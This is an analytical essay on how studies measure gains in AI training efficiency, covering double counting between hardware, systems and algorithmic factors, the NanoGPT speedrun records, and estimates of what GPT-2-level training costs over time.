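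Zhu also finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running the leading models rose 3 to 18× a year, while the price of reaching any fixed score fell. Dividing hardware progress out of the price per task would leave a residual below 1, which would mostly reflect a choice to spend more on better answers.

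### Which gains each study includes

The rates below cover different gains, so they are not directly comparable, even though most are multiples per year. "In part" means that a rate reflects a gain only through an imperfect estimate or an indirect effect.

| Study | What it tracks at fixed quality | Rate | Chip gains | Systems gains | Lower precision | Also included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
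| Hernandez and Brown | Training FLOPs | 1.7× a year | No | No | No | – |
| DAWNBench, as reported by Hernandez and Brown | Training cost in dollars | 184× in under a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cloud prices, adoption of known methods |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training FLOPs | 2.5× a year | No | In part | In part | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Training FLOPs, as 6ND | 2.7× a year | No | In part, through longer contexts | No | Better data |
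| *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues | Price of use, divided by hardware trend | about 3× a year | In part | Yes | In part | Better data, extra training compute |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price of use | 13× a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Profit margins, extra training compute |
| Zhu | Posted price per token | 2.1× a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Profit margins, extra training compute |

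## Where are gains counted twice, and where are they missed?

Estimates of overall progress often multiply a rate from one study by a rate from another. The cost identity offers a way to check such products:

cost = F × r / (P × U)

Cost equals F × r / (P × U), where F is the number of FLOPs needed, r is the price of a chip for one second, P is the chip's peak throughput and U is the utilization. Analysts may multiply a set of factors only if each term's change is included in exactly one of them. The product counts a gain twice if two factors include it, and misses the gain if none does.

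### One ledger, four totals

Suppose that new chips deliver 1.5 times as many 16-bit operations per dollar as old ones. They also support an 8-bit format with twice the 16-bit peak, but model FLOPs utilization (MFU) falls from 40% to 30% in that format. Meanwhile, a better recipe needs 1.3 times fewer FLOPs to reach the same loss. If 8-bit arithmetic doesn't hurt learning, the cost of reaching that loss falls by a factor of

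1.5 × 2 × (30 / 40) × 1.3 = 2.9

Other ways of combining the same facts give different totals:

| Account | Hardware | 8-bit switch | Recipe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.5× | 2 × 0.75 = 1.5× | 1.3× | 2.9× |
| Peak price-performance, 8-bit multiplier and recipe | 3.0× | 1.5× | 1.3× | 5.9× |
| Peak price-performance and recipe | 3.0× | – | 1.3× | 3.9× |
| 16-bit price-performance and recipe | 1.5× | – | 1.3× | 1.95× |

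Every number behind the 5.9× is correct by itself. A chip database would list 3.0×, because the new chips' fastest format offers three times the peak per dollar. An engineering team would report 1.5×, because switching to 8-bit makes training 1.5 times as fast. Both numbers include the doubling of P, so their product is twice what it should be.

The 3.9× figure includes the doubled peak once but omits the fall in utilization. Researchers commonly measure price-performance at a fixed precision and algorithmic gains in FLOPs, which gives the 1.95× figure. This avoids double counting but leaves the gain from the 8-bit format out of both measures.

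These errors compound. If the same changes happened three times in a row, the true gain would be 25×, but the account with the double count would give 200× and the one that misses the 8-bit switch would give 7.4×. The errors also change the recipe's share of the credit. On a log scale, the recipe accounts for 24% of the true gain, 15% of the double-counted 5.9×, and 39% of the 1.95× that misses the switch.

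### Products in published work

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe progress as two functions in sequence. Hardware price-performance converts dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency converts operations into model performance. This avoids double counting as long as both functions refer to the same operations. Pilz and colleagues treat lower-precision formats as hardware, so the algorithmic function should describe training at the lower precision, including any harm that precision does to learning. Utilization belongs in the hardware function because an idle chip produces no operations.

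Training costs also give a total against which to test the two trends. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200×. Over those four years, price-performance that doubles every two years gives 4×, and compute requirements that halve every nine months give about 40×, or 160× together. That is close to the observed fall, but the match may depend heavily on the choice of dates, since the cost in the DAWNBench contest fell 184-fold in under a year for almost the same accuracy target.

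Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI production in the United States grew by over 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, or more than 21-fold annually, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). They attribute this to growth in data-centre capacity, more efficient hardware and, above all, better algorithms. These three factors can be multiplied without double counting if capacity is measured in megawatts, hardware efficiency is measured in FLOP/s per watt, and the algorithmic factor comes from FLOP counts or from prices with hardware gains removed. Capacity measured in FLOP/s would already include the gains from better chips, so multiplying it by hardware efficiency would count them twice.

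Averaging estimates can introduce a milder form of the same error. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools estimates based on training FLOPs with a hardware-adjusted estimate based on prices, partly because the rates are similar. But similar rates can measure different things, and the price-based rate still includes systems gains. If a forecaster multiplies the pooled rate by growth in physical FLOPs, which also includes systems gains, the forecaster counts part of those gains twice.

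### Amodei's compute multipliers

In the 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "compute multiplier" for any innovation that shifts the curve relating training spending to capability. With a multiplier of 2, a developer could reach a given score on coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. The innovation may be a change to the model's architecture or a way to run the model more efficiently on its hardware. Amodei adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect.

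According to Amodei, every leading company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2× and occasionally about 10×. He cites a 2020 estimate that algorithms improved by 1.68× a year, which is Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time expressed as a yearly rate. He notes that this figure leaves out "efficiency and hardware", thinks progress has probably sped up since, and guesses that the rate is now about 4× a year.

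Amodei's 4× could cover either algorithms alone or the whole fall in cost. The whole fall seems more likely, because later in the essay he calls it the trend of the "cost curve decrease" and applies it to prices in dollars. He would expect a model as good as the leading US models of 2024 to cost 3 to 4 times less to train about a year after them. If DeepSeek-V3 also lags those models by a factor of 2 on the curve, a cost about 8 times lower would be on trend.

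On this reading, the 4× already includes gains from better chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that compute per dollar has grown about 1.4× a year, which would leave about 2.9× for systems gains, algorithms and data.

A forecaster should then multiply the 4× by growth in spending to get growth in effective compute. At Epoch AI's rate of 3.5× a year for leading language models, that gives 14× a year. Multiplying instead by growth in physical compute, 5× a year, would give 20× and count better chips twice. After five years, the resulting forecast would be about six times too high.

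### Byrnes's charge of double counting

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Amodei's 4× probably involves double counting, and gives two hypothetical examples.

In one, Anthropic trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The larger cluster has trouble exchanging data, so utilization falls to 40%, until engineers rewrite the software and bring it back to 60%. If the cluster doubled in size, the figures would be:

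| Stage | Chips, relative to the start | Utilization | Useful throughput, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 1 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Larger cluster, old software | 2 | 40% | 1.33 |
| Larger cluster, new software | 2 | 60% | 2.00 |

Throughput has only doubled, though the engineers could fairly say that their software made training 1.5 times as fast. Multiplying 2× for the chips by 1.5× for the software gives 3× because it omits the loss of utilization that the software reversed. With that loss included, the product is 2 × 0.67 × 1.5 = 2. Throughput per dollar has not improved, because doubling the number of chips also doubles the cost, and utilization ends where it began.

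Byrnes would rather count the recovery as part of the growth in compute. That gives the right total but, as Byrnes acknowledges, hides the engineers' work. The net change is enough for a forecast, but an account meant to explain progress should show both the loss and the recovery.

In the other example, Anthropic buys a chip that supports a lower-precision format. Its staff adapt the training method and software until the format works without much harm to the model, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. The staff might record this as an algorithmic gain, while an outside analyst would see chips with a higher peak throughput per dollar and record a hardware gain. The 5.9× in the ledger comes from counting this gain in both places.

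Both examples are real errors, but Byrnes offers no evidence that Anthropic counts this way beyond the size of the total. At 4× a year, seven years of progress would come to about 16,000×. Even allowing for slower progress in the past, Byrnes thinks Amodei's description implies at least about 3,000×, since three of the occasional 10× multipliers would already make 1,000×. Byrnes estimates that architectures, optimizers and similar changes have contributed only about 10× since 2018.

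If the 4× includes hardware, though, this gap is easier to close. Chip gains of 1.4× a year compound to about 10× over seven years. Multiplying that by Byrnes's 10×, 2× for utilization and the 12× measured for better data in the September 2026 experiment gives about 2,500×. That is probably too high, because better data and recipes together yielded a much smaller gain in that experiment than the product of their separate gains. Still, a total in the hundreds or low thousands is possible without double counting.

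One reader of the essay objected that Amodei's 4× describes the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes accepted the correction but doubted that progress had sped up much, since there were presumably more easy improvements to find in 2020. By contrast, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025, including gains from post-training. It tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, so its rate describes how quickly others can catch up, which may differ from the rate of progress at the frontier.

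Another commenter argued that Byrnes had overestimated systems gains, which an earlier version of the essay put at up to 20×. The commenter cited utilization of 30% for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM on one chip in 2019, 55% for MegaScale on 12,000 chips in 2024, and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. Byrnes then revised the essay to say that engineers work hard just to keep utilization steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* likewise finds that software gains outside the FLOP count look fairly minor.

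Flat utilization makes Byrnes's first example more worrying. A company could find a 1.2× kernel improvement every few months, record each one correctly, and still have the same utilization years later because each new cluster cancelled the previous gains. Multiplying the recorded improvements would then give a large total, even though U had no net change.

The double-counting objection therefore applies mainly to people who treat the 4× as purely algorithmic and multiply it by growth in compute, which Amodei doesn't do in the essay. We can't tell whether Anthropic's internal multipliers overlap without knowing the baseline for each one.

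### Should Hernandez and Brown's 44× be higher?

Hernandez and Brown's 44× leaves out gains from precision, utilization and kernels. Whether someone should add those gains depends on what they will multiply the result by.

Suppose lower precision and better kernels together tripled achieved throughput between 2012 and 2018. The 300,000-fold growth in training compute already includes the extra operations this allowed. Raising the efficiency gain up to 2018 from 25× to 75× would count them again, making effective compute appear to grow 22.5 million-fold instead of 7.5 million-fold.

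An exception would be if analysts had estimated compute from chip-hours, using peak 32-bit throughput and a fixed utilization. The compute trend would then exclude the tripled throughput, so it would be right to add it elsewhere.

The answer also changes if the question is how much cheaper it became to match AlexNet. The natural calculation multiplies 44× for algorithms by 11× for Moore's law, giving about 480×. Neither factor includes lower precision or better kernels, so a further 3× gain from those would belong in this product, whereas the other calculation already includes it.

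### Gains that grow with compute

When the size of an efficiency gain depends on compute, growth in compute is counted twice. Effective compute is C × f(C), where C is physical compute and f(C) is the gain over an older method at that scale. A larger C raises effective compute directly and may also raise f(C), even if no one has invented a better method.

Forethought illustrates the size of this effect with figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With the actual growth in compute, algorithms appear to have become 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10^18 FLOPs, the gain would have been only 155-fold. The remaining factor of about 138, nearly half the total on a log scale, required both new algorithms and more compute. Holding compute constant lengthens the apparent doubling time from about 7 months to about 13.

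Multiplying C by f(C) still gives the correct effective compute relative to the old method, but it is a mistake to treat the two growth rates as independent. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth in compute for notable models at 4.1× a year. In their hypothetical series of transformers with no new algorithms, efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 1.63× a year, so effective compute grows 6.7× a year. If compute stopped growing in this example, efficiency would stop rising too, and a forecaster who kept the 1.63× would wrongly predict continued progress.

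One commenter on Byrnes's essay doubts that the trend studies make this mistake, because they include models trained in different years with similar amounts of compute. If later models were no better at the same compute, a statistical fit should in principle show no algorithmic progress. In practice, the effects of compute and release date are hard to separate. Anson Ho, who led the best-known of these studies, now accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few innovations.

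### Gains that depend on the order

The order of the four terms in the cost identity doesn't affect their shares on a log scale, but improvements within F interact, so their shares depend on the order in which they are counted.

Suppose that improvement A alone makes training 2 times as efficient and improvement B alone makes it 3 times as efficient, but both together give only 4×. If A is counted first, each improvement gets credit for 2×. If B is counted first, B gets 3× and A gets 1.33×. The Shapley values, which average each improvement's credit over the two orders on a log scale, are 1.63× for A and 2.45× for B, which multiply to 4×.

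Image classifiers provide a real example of double counting. Hernandez and Brown cite a result that batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network during training, reduced the FLOPs needed for a given accuracy by 14×. GoogLeNet, which they credit largely to sparser connections, gained 4.3× over AlexNet. Those two gains multiply to 60×, more than the total gain of 44×. When Hernandez and Brown divide up ShuffleNet's 25× gain, they attribute 4.3× to sparsity, which leaves only 5.8× for batch normalization and shortcut connections combined. ShuffleNet didn't learn at all when they tried to train it without batch normalization, so measuring batch normalization's gain by removing it from the finished model would give an infinite value.

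Gundlach and colleagues saw the same kind of exaggeration in their transformer ablations, and compare it to judging progress in engines by putting a Ford Model T's engine into a modern car. The context can also make a gain look smaller. The optimizer Adam clearly helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers, so Adam would get less credit if it were added before the transformer than if it were added afterwards.

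Hardware and software can interact in the same way. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that better software for splitting work between chips lets developers use larger amounts of hardware efficiently. Such software has no use on a single chip but may be essential on a cluster of 10,000.

### Old methods that have quietly improved

A measured gain also depends on how well the old method performs, and researchers rarely run it exactly as people did at the time. Hernandez and Brown believe their version of AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original, which would make the measured gain too small.

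Gundlach and colleagues had to make a similar choice for their LSTM. The standard recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorizing a small dataset. They left dropout out because it made the LSTM worse on their much larger dataset. In one comparison, the best loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without. Leaving it out makes the comparison of architectures fairer, but the result doesn't measure how far practice has moved since 2012. Some of that change comes from having more text and would be counted as a gain from data.

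An annual rate also depends on the dates used to calculate it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports a 22,000-fold gain over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, or 3.0× a year. Gundlach and colleagues describe the same gain as covering the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, which would be only 2.5× a year. Anyone combining the rate with a hardware trend has to know which years it covers.

Joining two studies end to end can also count gains twice. If one covers 2012 to 2019 and the other starts in 2017, multiplying their totals counts two years of progress twice. At 1.7× a year, that overstates the total gain by a factor of about 2.9.

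### Gains and costs outside the identity

The identity describes one training run that reaches one target, so it leaves out effects on other runs or abilities. For example, versions of attention that store less data for each token have made longer contexts practical. Byrnes considers these methods very important but can't quantify their benefit. If the target is loss on short passages, an account based on the identity will count little or none of that benefit.

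Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which may lead them to better training recipes. The resulting fall in F looks purely algorithmic, although hardware helped produce it. Accounting for a single run can't show how much of the gain would have happened without the faster hardware.

Efficiency estimates can also leave out compute that a model depended on. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and used only 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. That is about a 33-fold reduction if we count only DistilBERT's own training, but the total is 103% of BERT's compute once we include training BERT. The saving is real for anyone who already has the larger model or can use its outputs, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach that level for the first time.

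### Embodied and disembodied progress

Economists have long dealt with a similar problem when they measure how much machines contribute to growth. Embodied technical change is built into new equipment, so a firm benefits only after it buys that equipment. Disembodied technical change, such as a better way to organize work, makes existing equipment more productive.

Chip gains are embodied, while better recipes and most systems gains are disembodied. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, builds in this difference. It describes growth in a society's stock of effective compute, E, as

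growth in E = E × g − δ × E + I × H × S

Here g is the growth rate of software efficiency, δ the rate at which hardware wears out or becomes obsolete, I the spending on new chips, H the operations per year that a dollar buys, and S the level of software efficiency. Better software raises the value of the whole stock (the first term), while better hardware affects only new purchases (the last term).

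Suppose a company's chips provide 100 units of compute. It loses 30% of them in a year, the depreciation rate *GATE* uses, and spends just enough to replace them at the old price-performance. If chips improve by 40%, that money buys 42 units instead of 30, and the fleet grows to 112. If software improves by 40% instead, the fleet immediately provides 140 units of effective compute. With both improvements it provides 112 × 1.4 = 157, while applying both 40% gains to the whole fleet would give 100 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 196. The full 40% chip gain applies only to a developer who trains entirely on new chips.

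Companies that serve models own chips of mixed ages, so dividing a fall in price by the improvement in the newest chips attributes too much of the fall to hardware.

Some gains are hard to place in the economists' categories. Fused kernels are software, but some work only on one generation of chips. Low-precision training needs both a new chip and a new method, so it is only partly embodied. *GATE* has no separate term for utilization. Its starting figure of about 10^18 operations per year per dollar assumes an H100 costs $30,000 and runs at about its 16-bit peak all year. A constant utilization below 100% would change only the level of compute, but if utilization rose, the model would have to include the gain in either H or S.

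Official statistics show one way to avoid counting embodied gains twice. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that the US consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. This means that a computer with the characteristics of a standard 2005 model became that much cheaper, not that people spent three-quarters less on a computer. Once statisticians treat a better computer as a larger quantity of computer, they must not also credit the same improvement to productivity. Similarly, growth in the physical FLOPs used for AI already includes the contribution of better chips.

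### A procedure for consistent accounts

1. **Fix the comparison.** State the loss or benchmark score to reach, the data used to measure it, the start and end dates, and the old method. Decide whether the account explains cost, time or effective compute.
2. **Record F, r, P and U at both dates.** Use the same precision for P and U, and include only the operations that the model requires in F. Record losses, such as a fall in utilization, as well as gains.
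3. **Give each decision one line.** If a switch to 8-bit changes P, U and F, enter its net effect once, and remove the higher peak from the hardware line.
4. **Measure improvements to the recipe together.** Do this at the scale of interest, because separate gains may not multiply. If the gain depends on scale, also report what it would have been at the old scale.
5. **Choose the right growth rate to multiply by.** A fall in cost that includes hardware goes with growth in spending. A FLOP-efficiency gain goes with growth in physical FLOPs.
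6. **Compare the product with an observed total.** Label any difference as unexplained instead of assigning it to algorithms. It also helps to extend a yearly rate over a longer period: Ho notes that 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as compute-efficient as GPT-2, which seems hard to explain by changes in the algorithms alone.

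## What does training the same model on fixed hardware show?

Training to the same loss on the same machine takes chip gains out of the account. In time = F / (n × P × U), the number of chips n doesn't change, and neither does their peak throughput P as long as the number format stays the same. Any saving in time must then come from fewer FLOPs or from higher utilization:

old time / new time = (F old / F new) × (U new / U old)

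Chip prices don't enter the comparison. Lower precision still does, since a change of format adds a factor of P new / P old.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest Keller Jordan founded in 2024, is a well-documented comparison of this kind. Contestants compete to train a small language model on eight H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 in the least time, measured on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The model may use about 124 million active parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2, but contestants can change the architecture, the optimizer, the schedule and the code. The target comes from llm.c, Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reimplementation of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to reach it.

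According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR used an AI coding tool to examine the code behind each record and classify the source of the idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas the contestants adapted by 3.0, and ideas they invented by 1.6. On a log scale, the ideas taken directly account for 55% of the gain. METR counts only one invention among the first 20 records, the Muon optimizer, but classifies a third of the later records as inventions.

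The contest started from a copy of a 2019 model, and contestants spent the first months catching up with methods that other researchers had already published, so not all of the 31× gain was new progress made in those two years. Gundlach spreads the gain in FLOP efficiency over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.61× a year. Over the 22 months of the contest, it would be about 6× a year.

Progress has also been uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts that the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The most recent records are much faster:

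| Date | Record | Speed relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 35× |
| October 2026, previous record | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| October 2026, new record | 6.7 seconds | 400× |

Wang (2026) credits the June record to an AI system from the company Recursive. The last row comes from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), which made training six times as fast in one step. Brunborg's method gives the network retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Some of the prediction then seems to happen outside the network, so this record is probably better seen as a different kind of model than as a faster way to train the old one.

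At 6.7 seconds, fixed overheads also start to matter. Gundlach points out that the contest's timing includes kernel warm-up and data loading, and recommends measuring FLOPs and the amount of training text instead as runs get shorter.

Small differences between records are hard to measure, even in longer runs, because nominally identical machines differ in speed. Contestants therefore rerun the previous record on their own machine and report how much faster their version is. In an example from a later note by METR, the rerun took 86.74 seconds and the new version took 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official record of 86.10, so the new record became 85.58.

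### How much came from fewer FLOPs

The speedrun's log lists times, but most of the FLOP counts have to be estimated from the code. Gundlach had the AI systems Claude and Codex estimate the training tokens and FLOPs behind each record. By these estimates, everything other than FLOP reductions made training only about 1.1 times as fast over the whole contest. The total speedup was 31×, so FLOP reductions account for about 28×, or 97% of the gain on a log scale.

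Token counts allow a rough check of Gundlach's figure. Jordan reports in *modded-nanogpt* that the 3-minute version needed 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for llm.c. Training time fell 15-fold and tokens fell 13.7-fold, so the machine processed only 1.1 times as many tokens per second. This agrees with Gundlach's figure if each token took about as many FLOPs as before.

The ceiling on utilization provides another check, which needs no FLOP estimates for the later records. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, the llm.c run took 7.4 × 10^18 FLOPs. It finished in 45 minutes on eight H100s, so each chip averaged 344 useful teraFLOP/s, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. Perfect utilization would have made the run only 2.9 times as fast, so the FLOPs must have fallen by at least 31 / 2.9 = 11×. FLOP-efficiency gains therefore account for at least 69% of the speed-up on a log scale, apart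 from a small allowance for the operations that contestants moved to 8-bit.

The contest left little room for systems gains because it started with good software. Gundlach notes that llm.c already used fused kernels and FlashAttention. It also processed 3.7 million tokens per second, whereas Schwartz, in *scaling gpt2*, reached 3 million on eight H100s with a model of the same size, after working through the known improvements one by one. Systems gains would have had a larger share if the contest had started from the slower code of 2019.

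The speedrun also has a larger track, with a baseline of 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92. Gundlach finds a wider gap there between the fall in FLOPs and the fall in time, though the two still match fairly well.

### Records that came from software

The gains from some records look too large for a total of 1.1×. The twelfth record adopted FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing fast attention kernels, and METR credits it with a 30% speed-up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions another 2024 record that gained 9% just by moving to a newer version of PyTorch. Together, these two speed-ups would make training over 1.4 times as fast.

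However, FlexAttention is only partly a systems gain, because it also lets a model attend only within a chosen window, and the kernel skips the arithmetic outside that window. In the original GPT-2 design, with contexts of 1,024 tokens, the core of attention adds about 15% to the 6ND count, so a window can't save much. With longer contexts it can save far more. The same record can therefore both lower F and raise U, and its time alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

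Brunborg lists the times before and after many records, which allows a fuller test. Between the 21st record and the 46th, training time fell from 180.8 to 132.2 seconds. Sorting the changes by their descriptions gives this split:

| Type of change | Speed-up | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1.08× | 25% |
| Software and recipe in the same record | 1.11× | 32% |
| Recipe only | 1.14× | 42% |
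| Total | 1.37× | 100% |

The first row includes faster exchange of gradients between chips, a PyTorch upgrade and a new kernel for multiplying matrices whose product is symmetric. That kernel probably also saves arithmetic, since one half of a symmetric matrix mirrors the other. The second row includes a record that both adopted FlashAttention-3 and changed the attention windows.

An earlier record moved the model's output layer to 8-bit arithmetic and cut training time from 204 to 188.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.08×. It also changed the learning-rate schedule, so the 8-bit arithmetic contributed at most 1.08× unless the other changes slowed training.

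The software-only records and the earlier PyTorch upgrade give a combined systems gain of about 1.2×. Adding FlexAttention, the 8-bit record and all the mixed records raises the gain to about 1.8×, which is still only 18% of the 31-fold speed-up on a log scale. Neither total covers the records after the 46th, when, according to METR, work on kernels became more common.

These totals can be consistent with Gundlach's 1.1× if other changes lowered throughput. Several records reduced the batch size, for example, which can decrease the number of tokens needed but also lower utilization. The 1.1× would then be the net change in throughput, while the list of records shows only the improvements.

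Errors in the FLOP estimates may also explain some of the difference. According to METR, an AI agent called Station discovered that the compiled code had not applied a setting for the attention window for months. Anyone who estimated FLOPs by reading the code could have assumed a window that the training run never used.

### What GPT-2 cost in 2019

Gundlach measures the systems gains that came before llm.c by comparing two training runs of the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The original run cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy's 2024 replication cost $672. Gundlach divides $50,000 by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer FLOPs, which leaves about $1,670. That is about 2.5 times $672, though Gundlach's post gives 2.25×. By the cost identity, this remaining factor should be the rise in utilization, plus any errors in the other factors.

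The factor of 10 is a calculated 11×, rounded down. The calculation compares Google's TPU v3, at 420 teraFLOP/s for $8 an hour, with an H100, at 1,979 teraFLOP/s for $3.44 an hour. But 1,979 is the H100's sparse 16-bit peak. With the dense peak of 989, the hardware is only 5.5 times cheaper per operation, and the residual rises to 4.5×.

The 2019 run may have cost less than the $43,000 in Willison (2026), which quotes Karpathy's calculation of 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. Google rented out the TPU v3 in boards of four chips, and the $8 was the hourly price of a whole board. The run therefore cost about $10,800 if OpenAI used 32 chips, which fill eight boards, and about $43,000 if it used 32 boards. The hardware comparison is still consistent because the 420 teraFLOP/s also applies to a whole board.

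| Calculation | Cost in 2019 | Cheaper hardware | Fewer FLOPs | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's inputs | $50,000 | 10× | 3× | 2.5× |
| Dense H100 peak | $50,000 | 5.5× | 3× | 4.5× |
| Dense peak, 32 boards | $43,000 | 5.5× | 3× | 3.9× |
| Dense peak, 32 chips | $10,800 | 5.5× | 3× | 1.0× |
| Dense peak, 32 boards, twice as many passes through the data | $43,000 | 5.5× | 6× | 1.9× |

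The last row is there because OpenAI never published how many passes GPT-2 made through its training text. Gundlach assumes 10 passes, or about 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI considers 12 the most credible figure, but its database uses 20 as an average over the possibilities.

These numbers also help show whether the run used 32 chips or 32 boards. If it made 12 passes over the data, it took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, and finishing in a week on 32 chips would have required 57% utilization. Twenty passes would have required 94%. Google's PaLM reached only 46% three years later, so 32 boards seems more likely, with utilization of 14 to 24%. Karpathy's 2024 run, which used about 30 billion tokens and 195 chip-hours, works out to 39% utilization.

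A systems gain of roughly 2 to 4× between 2019 and 2024 is therefore plausible, and it is probably larger than the gain the speedrun has added since. Gundlach also warns that the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. The threefold FLOP reduction is uncertain too, because it compares scores on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a short text. Karpathy trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that may suit this test particularly well.

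### A 707-fold speed-up and a 75-fold saving

METR cites two estimates of the total improvement since the original GPT-2. Parker Whitfill finds that training on fixed hardware has become 707 times as fast. METR gives Gundlach's figure as a cost reduction of about 75×.

Most of the gap comes from what each figure covers. The 75× is $50,000 divided by $672, the cost of Karpathy's 2024 run, so it includes cheaper hardware but no gains after that run. Whitfill's figure excludes cheaper hardware and presumably includes the gains from the speedrun. Dividing 75× by 5.5 to remove the hardware gain leaves 13.6×, and multiplying by the speedrun's 31× gives about 420×. That is within a factor of two of Whitfill's estimate, although it combines a gain measured at 1.5 billion parameters with one measured at 124 million.

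The two analyses differ more on throughput than on FLOP efficiency. According to METR, both find that FLOP efficiency improved by about 1.6 to 1.7× a year, or 27 to 41× over seven years. Dividing Whitfill's total gain of 707× by that range leaves 17 to 26× for throughput gains on the same machine. Gundlach also describes Whitfill's non-FLOP gains as substantial but smaller than the FLOP gains.

Higher utilization alone could hardly produce a gain this large, but METR notes that Whitfill's total includes the move to 16-bit arithmetic. An H100's 16-bit tensor-core peak is about 15 times its ordinary 32-bit peak. If Whitfill's baseline is 32-bit code on a modern chip, the switch to 16-bit could account for most of the throughput gain, and FlashAttention and other kernels could account for the rest. Gundlach's residual doesn't include this switch, because the TPU v3's peak of 420 teraFLOP/s is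 already a 16-bit figure.

Old code doesn't use a new chip's tensor cores, so a comparison on fixed hardware can still include a large gain that depended on chip design. Multiplying the 707× figure by a hardware trend that includes tensor cores would count that gain twice.

METR describes the result slightly differently in a later note, saying that the compute needed for a GPT-2-level model fell about 700-fold. If "compute" meant FLOPs, efficiency would have improved by about 2.6× a year, well above the 1.6 to 1.7× that METR reports for both analyses. The 700-fold figure makes more sense as a reduction in training time.

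### nanochat's 600-fold saving

Karpathy's newer project, nanochat, targets GPT-2's abilities rather than its loss. The goal is to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. By early 2026, nanochat could do this after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s, at a cost of about $73. Training GPT-2 originally cost $43,000, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600, or 2.5× a year.

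In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data together. Steven Byrnes suggests how the saving might divide among them:

| Source | Factor | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Software optimizations | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Product | 600× | 100% |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% annual rise in FLOP/s per dollar. Rental prices support it. At $3 per H100-hour, the price implied by nanochat's bill, an H100 provides 6.3 times as much peak dense 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar as the TPU board. Byrnes offers the other factors as a plausible way to make up the total, and adds that newer chips may suit transformers better in ways that peak FLOP/s doesn't measure. Some of the 2.5× attributed to software may therefore come from better chips.

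The uncertainty about TPU boards also affects Byrnes's split. If the 2019 run cost $10,800, nanochat's saving is only about 150×. Removing the hardware gain would leave about 23× for algorithms, software and data, instead of Byrnes's 100×.

Data has a large share partly because the target is a test score rather than a loss. The speedrun excludes gains from data by fixing the dataset. Gundlach estimates that including better data, and better use of it, would raise the speedrun's total from about 30× to about 300×, but bases this on rough accounts of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

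### Benchmarks that fix more of the run

Two benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons separate recipes from systems more strictly. AlgoPerf fixes the models, the data and the machine, and lets entrants change only the training algorithm. In the first competition, in 2024, an optimizer called Distributed Shampoo won one of the two divisions, training about 28% faster than a well-tuned variant of Adam. Like Muon, it adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. AlgoPerf measures time, so the result includes the time spent on the optimizer's extra arithmetic.

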